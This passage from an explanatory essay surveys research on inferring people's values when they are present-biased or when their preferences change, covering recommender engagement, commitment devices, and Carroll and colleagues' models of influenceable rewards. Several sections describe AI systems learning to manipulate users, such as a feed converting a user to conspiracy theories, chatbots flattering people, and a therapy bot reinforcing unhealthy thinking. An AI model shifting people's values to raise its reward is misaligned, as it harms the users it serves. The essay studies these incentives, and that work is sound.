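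If Alice had simply wanted a doughnut and known that both branches were open, she would have gone to the nearer one. The algorithm can therefore infer that either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and likes the café more than doughnuts, but not by enough to walk past them. If she may not know about the nearer branch, it is also possible that she simply likes doughnuts. Beth's detour has another possible explanation too, because it passes a closed noodle shop and she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

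Evans and colleagues also gave the algorithm data on three lunches by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. An observer who assumed consistency would conclude that she prefers doughnuts. The algorithm assigned a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because the detour suggests that she was avoiding temptation.

The researchers tested whether these inferences are sensible by asking people to make them. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier lunches that suggested a liking for the café, then either Alice's route or Beth's, and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In the second, people saw no earlier lunches and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The algorithm's three leading explanations of each route matched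 the participants', and both rankings placed false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. In the third, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% thought the person preferred the café.

The similarity between the 54% and the algorithm's 59% is weak evidence that people reason like the algorithm. The 54% is 27 people out of 50, which is hard to tell from an even split. It is also a share of people, whereas the 59% is a level of confidence. If all 50 people had shared the algorithm's confidence and given the likelier answer, they would all have said the café. The first experiment is better evidence, although its participants chose among explanations the researchers supplied.

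None of the experiments tested whether the inferences were correct, since Alice and Beth don't exist. Evans and colleagues accept that researchers need a better standard than other people's guesses. Their model also makes the normative assumption that Alice's undiscounted utilities are what she really prefers, and that her discounting is a flaw in how she pursues them. Someone who thought her wish for a doughnut at the door mattered as much as her plan could use the same algorithm and interpret its results differently.

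### What stays hidden when the bias is known

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't work out a person's reward function from her behaviour without knowing her planner. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) proved that for people who discount hyperbolically, knowing the planner often isn't enough, even if the observer knows their exact discount function and how noisy they are, and can watch them for ever.

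Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent. A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, whatever she comes to prefer later. A naive agent makes a new plan at every step and assumes she will carry it out. A sophisticated agent picks the best action given what she will really do afterwards. In the paper's gym example, the resolute agent buys a membership and exercises, the naive agent buys one and goes home, and the sophisticated agent doesn't buy one. If the agents discount exponentially, all three behave the same way. Skalse and Abate then add Boltzmann noise to each definition.

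A person's choices in a given situation show how much better one option is for her than another, but not how good it is to be in that situation. This missing information is mostly harmless if she discounts exponentially, because the same plan is best under every reward function that fits her behaviour. With any other discounting, two reward functions can fit her behaviour equally well even though different plans are best under them for someone without her bias.

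Suppose, for example, that an observer knows a woman is naive and has β = 0.5. He sees her pay for gym entry on Sunday and stay at home on Tuesday.

| | She wants to be fit | She likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for signing up, including the fee | −1 | +1 |
| Reward for exercising, on the day | −6 | −1 |
| Benefit the next day | 10 | 0 |
| Value of signing up, as she sees it on Sunday | −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 1 |
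| Value of exercising, as she sees it on Tuesday | −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising without present bias | 4 | −1 |

The values that govern her choices are identical in both columns. Even if her choices were noisy, she would sign up at the same rate in both cases and stay away at the same rate, so further observation wouldn't help distinguish them. Yet an assistant trying to correct for her bias should get her to the gym in one case and leave her alone in the other.

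Skalse and Abate show that examples like this exist in nearly any environment where a person's choices affect what happens next. In such an environment, every reward function has a counterpart that fits her behaviour equally well but has a different best plan under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discounter gives the next step the same weight relative to the present as she does. In this example, that discounter would halve the weight with each day of delay and would stay at home in both cases. The theorems cover tasks that end within a fixed number of steps.

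The result concerns what we can infer from behaviour alone in one environment. We might reasonably guess that more people want to be fit than enjoy owning unused memberships. We could also change what we offer her. If the contract with the fine cost the same as ordinary entry, the woman who wants to be fit would not object to it, since she expects to go, but the woman who likes memberships would refuse because she knows she won't exercise.

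Economists have met the same problem in data on purchases and health care. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) shows that for sophisticated people, any values of β and δ will fit the choices perfectly if we pick the right utilities. This includes β = 1, so a time-consistent person could always have made the same choices. To rule out any values, economists have to make assumptions about utilities. For example, they might assume that exercise is equally tiring in an ordinary week and in the week before a race, but has a greater later benefit before the race. How much more often someone trains before the race then shows how much weight she gives to the future.

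Two such assumptions usually leave only a limited number of possible pairs of β and δ. But in their simulations the data determined the product of β and δ much more precisely than either number by itself. Someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, who has a self-control problem, gives tomorrow half the weight of today, and so does someone with β = 1 and δ = 0.5, who is just very impatient. They differ in how they weigh tomorrow against the day after, which choices made today reveal only indirectly. Abbring and colleagues suggest that willingness to restrict one's own future options would be better evidence of a self-control problem, since an impatient but consistent person gains nothing from it.

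Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, reach a more hopeful result. They give conditions under which an automated investment adviser can recover both a client's utilities and her discount weights from an accurate model of the market and her whole strategy for spending and investing. This client is an easier case than the woman at the gym. Her weights are attached to calendar dates, such as the year her children start college, and stay the same as time passes, so she doesn't abandon her plan. The paper's learning algorithm makes the stronger assumption that she discounts exponentially.

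### Two selves on a platform

Twitter users spent more time on a feed whose political tweets they said they didn't want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how this can happen even when a platform cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it.

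In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self enjoys items worth v on average, and gives up W for each one, which is the value of doing something else with the time. After each item she still wants more with probability q, and otherwise has had enough. But whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p moreishness. If she visits at all, then on average

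number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she saw after she had had enough. The reflective self knows this and stays away from the platform if her expected welfare is negative.

Let v be 3, W be 1 and q be 0.5, so that she wants two items on average.

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
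|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | None, because she stays away | 0 |

As a platform makes its content more moreish, the user's visits grow longer until she suddenly deletes her account. Her visits are longest just before that point, when she gets nothing out of them. But the platform could also have reached five items per visit by leaving p at 0 and raising q to 0.8, with content that stays interesting for longer, and her welfare would then be 10. The platform can't use the length of her visits to distinguish the two cases.

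Longer visits can leave people worse off even if they have no impulsive self. For example, a series of ten instructional videos may keep someone watching longer than a single good one but serve her less well. But if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

Under this model, a platform can test for moreishness by asking people how satisfied they were and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. If satisfaction falls in the longest visits, moreishness is probably the cause. As a remedy, the platform can insert breaks. Suppose it replaces a quarter of the items, chosen at random, with breaks that bring no pleasure, tempt nobody and leave the user's appetite unchanged. For the user with p = 0.75, the average visit falls from five items to about four and her welfare roughly doubles, from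 1 to 2.0. For the user with p = 0 and q = 0.8, the same breaks lower welfare from 10 to 8.3. Imposing breaks on everyone would therefore help some users and harm others.

These results come from a simple model in which items are interchangeable and users know exactly how tempting a platform is. Kleinberg and colleagues also stipulate that only the reflective self's welfare counts. Most people who have scrolled late into the night would probably agree, but the choice needs a defence in harder cases.

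### Which self to serve

Stuart Armstrong describes a harder case in *Humans are not agents*. A woman doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but every year she wants to live until the next, and we can predict that she will always want this. Suppose she needs a yearly treatment to stay alive, and an AI assistant books it for her. What should the assistant do when she turns a hundred?

The assistant could side with the planner. There is a good argument for this in the gym case. Every day before Tuesday, the woman wants to go on Tuesday, and on Wednesday she is glad if she went. Only the self who has to make the effort objects. The argument is weaker for the hundred-year-old woman, because nobody will be glad afterwards that she stopped, and she may have made her plan when she had no idea what being a hundred was like. The planner can also be wrong, for instance about how tired the gym-goer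 will be on Tuesday. And because of the results on identifiability, the assistant may have partly made up the planner it follows.

The assistant could instead side with the present self, which at least respects the person who is there to say yes or no. But a present self also makes decisions for later selves who can't yet object, and an assistant that always deferred to her would behave like the host with the crisps. In Armstrong's case, it would keep the woman alive for ever, one year at a time, even though each of her selves wanted only one more year.

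A third possibility is to look for a bargain. Suppose that a walk costs 2 on the day and brings 5 the day after.

| Option | Value to the planner | Value on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Gym | 2 | −1 |
| Walk | 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 1.5 | 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the woman does nothing when her selves can't agree, both of them gain from the walk, and the Nash bargaining that was fair to the couple choosing a holiday also selects it. An assistant that suggested a walk would probably do more good than one that nagged her about the gym. But the outcome depends on what happens if her selves don't agree. If she has already signed a contract that gets her to the gym, the planner has no reason to settle for a walk. Bargaining therefore favours whichever self acted first. It also requires a list of parties, and in Armstrong's case every extra year adds another self who wants to go on living.

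Trust law deals with similar conflicts. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, discuss systems run by people who owe others a legal duty of loyalty, as trustees do. When a trust's beneficiaries disagree, the trustee has a duty of impartiality, which doesn't require treating them all equally but forbids decisions based on favouritism or the trustee's own interests. Benthall and Shekman are writing about separate people, which a person's selves are not. Still, the duty would rule out an assistant that sided with the impulsive self because its maker earned money from longer visits. It wouldn't determine how much weight an honest assistant should give each self.

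Armstrong argues that the woman may be unable to decide for herself which of her preferences should win, because she may have no settled view until someone discusses it with her. He imagines that the assistant running her diary must arrange a meeting with one of two philosophers. One will persuade her to follow her long-term preferences and the other her short-term ones, and whichever she meets first will convince her for good. The assistant can then truthfully say that it is doing what she wants, although it settled what she wants when it made the appointment. This is a difficulty for Kanwal and Tran, who want AI systems to keep a person's changing values "reflectively endorsed", because the woman would endorse either result on reflection. They also ask for limits on manipulation, but the assistant can't avoid influencing her, because she has to meet one of the philosophers.

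Offering her a commitment gives the assistant a kind of evidence that her ordinary behaviour doesn't. It also leaves the choice to her, but this doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the assistant decides when to make the offer, and the timing determines which self answers. On Sunday she would pay up to 2 for the contract with the fine, but on Tuesday morning she wouldn't sign it even if it were free.

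Commitments can also hurt people who only partly understand themselves. Suppose the woman thinks her β is 0.55 when it is really 0.5. She expects to value exercise at 0.55 × 10 − 6 = −0.5 on Tuesday, so she signs a contract with a fine of 0.7, thinking that will be enough to make her go. On Tuesday she values exercise at −1, so she stays at home and pays the fine, which leaves her worse off than if she had no contract. A larger fine would prevent this, but she would lose more if something else kept her at home. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she will be ill on Tuesday, and that exercising while ill has a disutility of 20. A contract with a fine of 3 is still worth signing, because if she is ill she can pay the fine and stay in bed. On Sunday she values that contract at 0.5 × (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3) = 0.95. She would value a contract that forced her to exercise even when ill at 0.5 × (0.7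 × 4 − 0.3 × 10) = −0.1.

A less strict commitment lets her cancel, but only with notice. If she must cancel Tuesday's session by Sunday, she decides while the effort is still in the future and she values the session at 2. She will then cancel only for a real reason, such as an injury or a lasting loss of interest in exercise, and not because of present bias.

The same rule would be terrible for the woman of a hundred, who asks for another year only when the last one is running out and would die before a long notice period ended. If the assistant books the treatment and she later regrets it, she can decline the next one, but if it wrongly withholds the treatment, nobody can correct the mistake. This is a strong reason to follow her present wish, and it doesn't apply at the gym, where missing a session does little harm. But the reason will be just as strong when she is a hundred and one, and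 an assistant that acts on it every year will give her the endless life she planned not to have.

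## Formal models of people whose values change or can be changed

The lawyer's values changed, and an assistant may have helped change them. Models of conflicting plans cover neither the change nor the assistant's possible influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover both.

### Reward functions that change

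An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process has a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for what the person values at the moment. Each action a affects the next situation s′ and the person's next values θ′ together, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state, because the methods engineers use to learn reward functions also pick up beliefs, moods and appetites.

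Suppose a feed shows a user four items, one after another, and each can be news or gossip. At first she values news at 1 and gossip at 0. Seeing a single item of gossip permanently changes her value for news to 0 and her value for gossip to 3. We can score two policies in three ways.

| Values that score the items | Always news | Always gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial values | 4 | 0 |
| Her values at each step | 4 | 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
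| Her final values | 4 | 12 |

Maximising total reward doesn't determine which policy serves her better, because it leaves open whose values to use when scoring each item. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every set of values the person could come to hold.

If we include her values in the state, just as the modeller of the diner included last night's dish, an AI can maximise one fixed function on her behalf even though her values change. Carroll and colleagues prove that once we have decided how to score whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process has the same best policies, provided its state records everything that has happened. But we could build that fixed function from any row of the table, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one.

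### How training can reward influence

Engineers who assume fixed preferences still end up with one of these rows, depending on when they collect people's judgments. A recommender system that learns from clicks scores each item by what the user wants at that moment. If it plans several items ahead, it gains 9 by showing gossip and only 4 by showing news. It can change the user's tastes without being instructed to, because they are part of the environment that its actions affect.

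Language models usually learn from annotators who judge a response after reading it, which resembles scoring by final values. A response can then score well by improving on the alternatives or by changing the reader's standards, for instance through flattery or an air of authority. If engineers instead learn a reward function once and train a system to maximise it over long conversations, they are scoring by initial values. Carroll and colleagues say that all these correspondences depend on simplifications. For example, the annotators are usually not the people who will use the system.

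Carroll and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

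Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's values develop under the system with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective makes her values develop differently. This definition includes changes that are only side effects. If the best way to teach someone Italian also gives her a taste for Italian films, that counts as influence even though the system gains nothing from the new taste.

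They cite flattery by chatbots and clickbait in feeds as behaviour that fits their analysis. This is weak evidence that training rewards systems for changing people's values, because people may already like flattery. A better test would be to train three copies of one language model, one on ratings people give before a conversation, one on ratings they give just after it, and one on ratings they give a month later. If the timing of ratings creates incentives to influence people, the copies should differ in how much they change what new users want.

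### Eight rules for whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. To apply them to the feed, suppose that without it the user would read four news items on her own and keep her initial values.

| Rule | Whose values score each item | What the feed shows |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that moment | Gossip (9 against 4) |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Gossip (12 against 4) |
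| Initial reward | The user's at the start | News (4 against 0) |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at that moment without the feed | News (4 against 0) |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that moment, but the feed must not alter how her values develop | News, because gossip breaks the constraint |
| Myopic reward | The user's at that moment, looking only one item ahead | News (1 against 0) |
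| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks as correct | News or gossip, depending on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to hold | News, because gossip is worse than no feed by her initial values |

Maximizing real-time reward can favor changing a person's values, even though its appeal is that the person living through each moment judges it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this objection with Bob, who rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates being shown one at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 30. A system that maximizes real-time reward and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

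The objection that Bob would have rated conversion below −100 if it were really so bad for him could lead to an endless escalation of ratings. Over ten steps, constant exposure scores 800 and leaving him alone scores 100, so he would have to rate the first exposure below −800 to prevent it. The converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and so on.

The reply also assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale. In the feed example, we could divide the user's later values by three, so that news is worth 0 and gossip 1. Her later choices would stay the same, since the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. But the total for gossip would now be 3, below the 4 for news, so maximizing real-time reward would mean recommending news.

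Final reward relies on hindsight, which is sensible when people's judgment improves with time. But the AI can influence the values a person will have when looking back. It would convert Bob even if it planned only one step ahead, because it would score that step by his converted values.

Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but poetry wouldn't make him happy, and he would hate it once he became a poet. Under final reward, the best policy pushes him to write at every step except the last, when it stops so that he returns to his old ambition and approves of the time he spent writing.

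An assistant that judges outcomes by a person's initial values can still change those values, even though the new ones won't count. Derek's initial values favour a life of poetry, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there, although he now rates every step at −10. His values change as a side effect of giving him what he used to want.

Natural shifts reward allows for changes in people's values that would have happened without the system. Suppose the user's friends would have given her the taste for gossip after the first item anyway. The best plan is then one item of news followed by three of gossip, which scores 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. But this objective gives the system no incentive to help her improve on the values she would have developed without it. The objective also pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone.

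Constrained real-time reward protects both Bob and Derek by ruling out every policy that alters how their values develop. It would also rule out a tutor whose teaching leads pupils to love mathematics. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

Myopic reward makes the system ignore the future, so it can't plan to profit from a change in the user's values. But the system can still change those values by accident, and it can't carry out useful plans that take several steps. It also encourages Derek to write, because his present self wants to.

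Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right values. These could be what a person would want if she were better informed, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, or what she would want after correcting for known biases. The designer has to justify the choice, and even then the system may lead the person away from the values it optimizes for, as it would if the designer chose Derek's ambition.

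Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a cautious alternative. It allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to hold. Among those policies, it rules out any policy if another is better by at least one set of values and no worse by the others. But when the person's possible values conflict strongly, as Bob's do, doing nothing may be the only policy left.

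How cautious ParetoUD is depends on what would happen without the system. In the feed example, gossip fails because the user would otherwise have read news worth 4 by her initial values. If she would instead have read nothing, inaction scores 0 by both sets of values. Four items of gossip score 0 by her initial values and 12 by her later ones, so ParetoUD allows them. It also allows four items of news or any mixture of the two, and gives no reason to choose between these options. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as inaction is hard in practice.

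### Change the user would welcome

In the feed example, maximizing initial reward protects the user from gossip. The same numbers could describe a music player, with pop songs in place of news and opera in place of gossip. After one aria, the user would value opera at 3 and be glad to have discovered it. But opera is worth 0 by her initial values, so the system plays four pop songs and she never discovers that she would like opera.

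Carroll and colleagues illustrate what they call reward lock-in with an imagined therapy chatbot. Its engineers learn a reward function from a patient called Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If they train the chatbot to maximise that reward function over long conversations, it may encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them without the chatbot.

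Regularly updating the reward function might not free Charlie from the chatbot's influence, because if the chatbot has kept his views in place, he will express the same views when the engineers ask again. If a system first learned Bob's values after he had become a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovered, it would try to convert him again.

Carroll and colleagues argue that no rule can distinguish gossip from opera if it uses only the numbers. Their example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone, but her numbers are exactly the same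 as his, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them alike.

This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns what an observer can learn from behaviour. Here, even complete information about every reward function the person could have and how each action would change her doesn't determine what the machine should do.

A fuller description than these numbers could separate the two cases, since conspiracy theories are usually false and Diana may have told her trainer last week that she wanted to get fit. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that engineers could elicit everything that matters. Their own model also can't directly represent a preference about the change itself. Diana's reward function can score a nudge, but it can't separately record that she wants to become someone who enjoys exercise.

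### How far ahead the system plans

Researchers have disagreed about whether systems should plan less far ahead to avoid influencing people. Doing so helps in the feed example. A system that plans one item ahead shows news, which scores 1, rather than gossip, which scores 0. Over two items, gossip scores 0 + 3 = 3 and news scores 2, so a system that plans two items ahead can score higher by changing the user.

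Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a system that maximises real-time reward. It covers a person with two possible sets of values, where the change from one to the other is irreversible and the result of each action is certain. Suppose her long-run average reward after the change, judged by her new values, would be higher than it could ever be without the change. A system that plans far enough ahead will then change her values, however much reward is lost at first. For instance, if the user rated her first item of gossip at −100 instead of 0, always showing gossip would still earn more total reward over 52 items or more, with a total of 53 against 52 when there are exactly 52 items.

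A short horizon also prevents some kinds of influence entirely, because a system can't learn in training to influence people in ways that take more steps than it plans ahead. But some influence takes only one step. Suppose a reader values clickbait at 2 and news at 1, and after one item of clickbait she stops trusting the feed and values everything on it at 0. A system that plans one item ahead shows her clickbait at once, so over four items she gets a total of 2, whereas four items of news would have given her 4. A system that plans all four items shows three of news and then clickbait, for a total of 5. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

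The incentive can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In another of their examples, influence gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, falling by 1 at each later step. Without influence, the reward is 1 at every step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an engineer who tested the system at 5 and 20 steps would miss the incentive.

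Even where a horizon of one step works, it limits what the system can do for people. An AI tutor optimized only for the pupil's next answer would have no incentive to teach her algebra she won't need until next year. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

### Inferring values from before the AI

Vanessa Kosoy proposes that an AI should infer a user's values only from the user's past, up to when the AI begins to influence that person. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she argues that the AI would then have no perverse incentive to modify the user, because values acquired later would not count.

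The proposal is part of a larger scheme that Kosoy calls Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would consider many hypotheses about the universe, find the agents in each one, and work out which of them is its user. She imagines the AI starting up in a room where the user can see everything it prints and a camera shows the AI much of what the user does. The AI could then identify the user as the agent with whom it has the quickest and most direct mutual influence. The same causal analysis would show when the AI's influence began. Kosoy describes the scheme as informal and speculative, and it depends on mathematics that nobody has yet worked out.

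Kosoy's proposal resembles initial reward, but the AI would know much more about the person. It would treat her as a program and so know how she would act in situations she has never been in. If she has always been disposed to love opera, the AI might attribute that taste to her before she has heard any. The proposal would have to specify whether the AI should treat this disposition as a hidden taste or as a tendency to change.

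Removing the benefit of changing someone doesn't prevent side effects, as Derek's case shows. A second difficulty arises if the user wanted her tastes to grow. Suppose that before she met the AI, she valued each pop song at 1, each aria at 0, and discovering a new interest at 5. By those values, one aria followed by three pop songs scores 5 + 3 = 8, more than four pop songs (4) or four arias (5). The AI would therefore introduce her to opera and then play three pop songs she no longer enjoys.

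She could avoid this if her earlier self had also wanted the AI to serve whatever tastes she developed later. But that would give the AI a reason to steer her towards tastes that are easy to serve, so she would also have to say something about how her tastes are allowed to change.

It is also unclear which part of the past should count. If an AI first meets the lawyer when she is forty-one, her past includes both her ambition to be a partner and her decision to teach. Kosoy says her framework may need extending for people whose preferences vary over time. She also thinks it may handle them automatically, if a person's selves at different times act like one agent because each expects the others to reason the same way. That seems more likely for the woman at the gym, whose selves all want to be healthy, than for the lawyer, whose earlier self thought teaching was a waste. And if someone has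 talked to chatbots since childhood, other AI systems may have influenced her before she met this one.

### Setting limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran make the path of a person's preferences the thing to govern. In their model, the AI estimates how well her life goes over the whole path and tries to improve it, subject to five constraints:

- Her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values should not conflict too much with one another.
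- At the end of the period, she should not be too dissatisfied with the path she took.
- Her preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline.
- Her factual errors about matters that shape her preferences should not be expected to grow.
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

They also separate the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how a screen presents the options. Designers control how the interaction works, so they can be responsible for its effects even if the algorithm is not at fault. For example, if a feed plays the next video automatically, an engineer can study how autoplay affects people's tastes separately from how the choice of videos affects them.

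Looking back from the end doesn't protect the feed's user, because after four items of gossip she is content with the path she took. The limit on distance could protect her. If we treat her two values as coordinates, the distance between (1, 0) and (0, 3) is √10, or about 3.2, so a limit of 2 would rule out gossip, but it would also rule out opera, which has the same numbers. Kanwal and Tran address this by choosing the baseline to suit the context. In education, for example, the AI might be compared with a human tutor. If a good tutor would have taught her to love opera, an AI that did the same would stay within the limit.

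Their formula for the distance has a flaw, however. It measures the distance between the average of the preferences she might end up with under the AI and the same average under the baseline. Suppose an AI tosses a coin to decide whether to push a moderate voter to the far left or the far right. Her average position across the two outcomes hasn't moved, so the formula gives a distance of zero. This seems easy to fix by measuring how far each possible outcome is from the baseline and then averaging those distances.

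Kanwal and Tran describe another constraint as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits her distance from the baseline at each moment. It could therefore allow a jump in one day as well as a drift over ten years. To slow change, it would have to limit how far the AI can move her from one step to the next.

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD as so conservative that it would often recommend inaction. Their own approach allows more influence, but it leaves the designer to set the limits, the baselines and the measures of conflict and regret. They offer no experiments. Panel surveys could provide a starting point by showing how far people's values usually move without much influence from AI. But Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction. They also want the requirements to grow with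 a system's influence, so a spelling checker would need much less scrutiny than an AI companion that someone talks to every night.

### Learning about values one already had

When people's values appear to change, they may only have learned something. In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that we can usually explain changes in behaviour without supposing that tastes have changed. On their view, someone who listens to a lot of music comes to enjoy it more because she gets better at appreciating it, while her utility function stays the same.

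In the feed example, the value of always showing gossip depends on why the user's preferences seem to change. If she would have enjoyed gossip from the start but didn't know it, and read news only because she thought she liked it, her true values were 0 for news and 3 for gossip all along, so always showing gossip is worth 12. If she first had to learn who the people in the stories were, the first item was worth nothing and the others were worth 3 each, for a total of 9. If she likes gossip only because she believes false rumours, and would lose interest if she knew the truth, her initial values were right and always showing it is worth 0.

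These totals match the ones for final, real-time and initial values. In each case, the user has one fixed utility function, and the facts about her determine which total is correct. A defender of fixed utility functions could therefore say that the eight rules only seem to conflict because we don't know enough about the person. This fits Kosoy's view that limited information explains much of people's apparent irrationality.

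Some preferences clearly do change because beliefs change. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier research, inaccurate folk theories could shape students' preferences about education, and correcting those beliefs changed the preferences. Carroll and colleagues also think that a change in belief alone should generally not count as a change in the reward function. They suggest that an AI could be scored by how the person would judge its actions if her beliefs were correct, so that it would gain nothing by deceiving her. But they warn that separating beliefs from values is very difficult, and that someone has to decide which beliefs are correct.

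Accurate information can also change people in ways this view doesn't explain. An AI might tell the emigrant facts only about poverty at home, or only about political repression abroad. Neither set of facts would necessarily make her beliefs less accurate, so both could meet Kanwal and Tran's condition on factual errors. If she has no settled preference yet, the AI's choice of facts may help to form one.

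An AI could sometimes find out which kind of change has occurred. If the feed's user loses interest after learning that the rumours are false, a false belief was the cause. If she stays interested, the AI could check how she rated the first item. If she already had a taste for gossip, she should have enjoyed that item straight away. If she rated it 0 and the second item 3, she has either learned to follow the stories or come to want something new. The ratings don't distinguish these two explanations, and she may not know which is right if asked.

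## Formal models of people who take their moral compass from others

Suppose the priest who advised the son about his dying father had misread the medical notes. If the son took the priest's view as evidence of what is right, he should now give it less weight. We can call this evidential deference. But the son may simply want whatever the priest wants, in which case the misreading matters to him only if it makes the priest change his mind. We can call this constitutive deference, because the priest's values constitute the son's.

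Both kinds of deference usually lead to the same behaviour, except in unusual cases. If a stroke made the priest much harsher, a son who deferred evidentially would look for another adviser, while a son who deferred constitutively would become harsher too. Most people who defer probably do so in both ways, trusting a parent or a church partly because its judgment seems reliable and partly because it is their own parent or church.

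### Other people's views as evidence

Ana and Ben each rate a plan to open a homeless shelter on their street, on a scale from 0 to 10. Before they talk, Ana's own judgment is 0 and Ben's is 10. If they both believe that there is a right answer, that they are equally reliable, and that their mistakes are independent, each should move to 5. If they instead agree that Ben's judgment deserves three times as much weight as Ana's, each should move to 7.5.

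Either way, they end up with the same rating. Robert Aumann proved more generally in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior beliefs, and each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their conclusions must match. So if Ana and Ben still differ after a long and honest discussion, either they started from different assumptions, for instance about who is more reliable, or they aren't treating each other's opinions purely as evidence.

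Someone who defers evidentially must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Ben hears Ana's rating of 0, moves his own to 5, and then tells her his new rating. She should adopt it, because it already includes her view. If she mistakes it for an independent opinion and averages it with her 0, she ends up at 2.5.

### Learning values by watching people

Children rarely hear anyone's values stated as ratings. They have to infer what the people around them value, and then come to share those values or not. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model both steps. They represent a person's morality by the weights she gives to other people's welfare:

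value of an outcome = (1 − γ) × her own welfare + γ × Σ α_j × (welfare of person j)

Here γ is how much she cares about others overall, and α_j is how much she cares about person j in particular. Most of α_j comes from general principles:

α_j = φ_j + Σ w_p · f_p(j)

f_p(j) is 1 if person j has relationship p to the person being modeled and 0 otherwise, and w_p is the weight she gives that relationship. The relationships are kinship, sharing a group, direct cooperation, sharing a wider cooperative community, and simply being a person. φ_j is an attachment that these relationships don't explain, such as love for a particular outsider. If she gives kinship a weight of 0.5 and being a person a weight of 0.1, and the other terms are 0, she values a stranger at 0.1 and a cousin at 0.6. We can then predict how she would treat a cousin she has never met.

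To infer these weights, the learner assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational and applies Bayes' rule to their choices. The model is hierarchical: she also assumes that individuals' weights vary around their group's average, and she estimates the averages and the individual weights together. She can therefore learn something about the rest of a group by watching a few of its members. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, where the learner saw up to 2,000 decisions, the vast majority by her family and her own group. She quickly inferred the weights of the people close to her but remained very uncertain about the other group.

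At this point she knows what other people value, which is not evidence that they are right unless she has some reason to trust them. The next step is external alignment, in which she adopts the values of the people she values. She chooses the weights that minimise

Σ_j α_j · Σ_p (w_p − w_p^j)²

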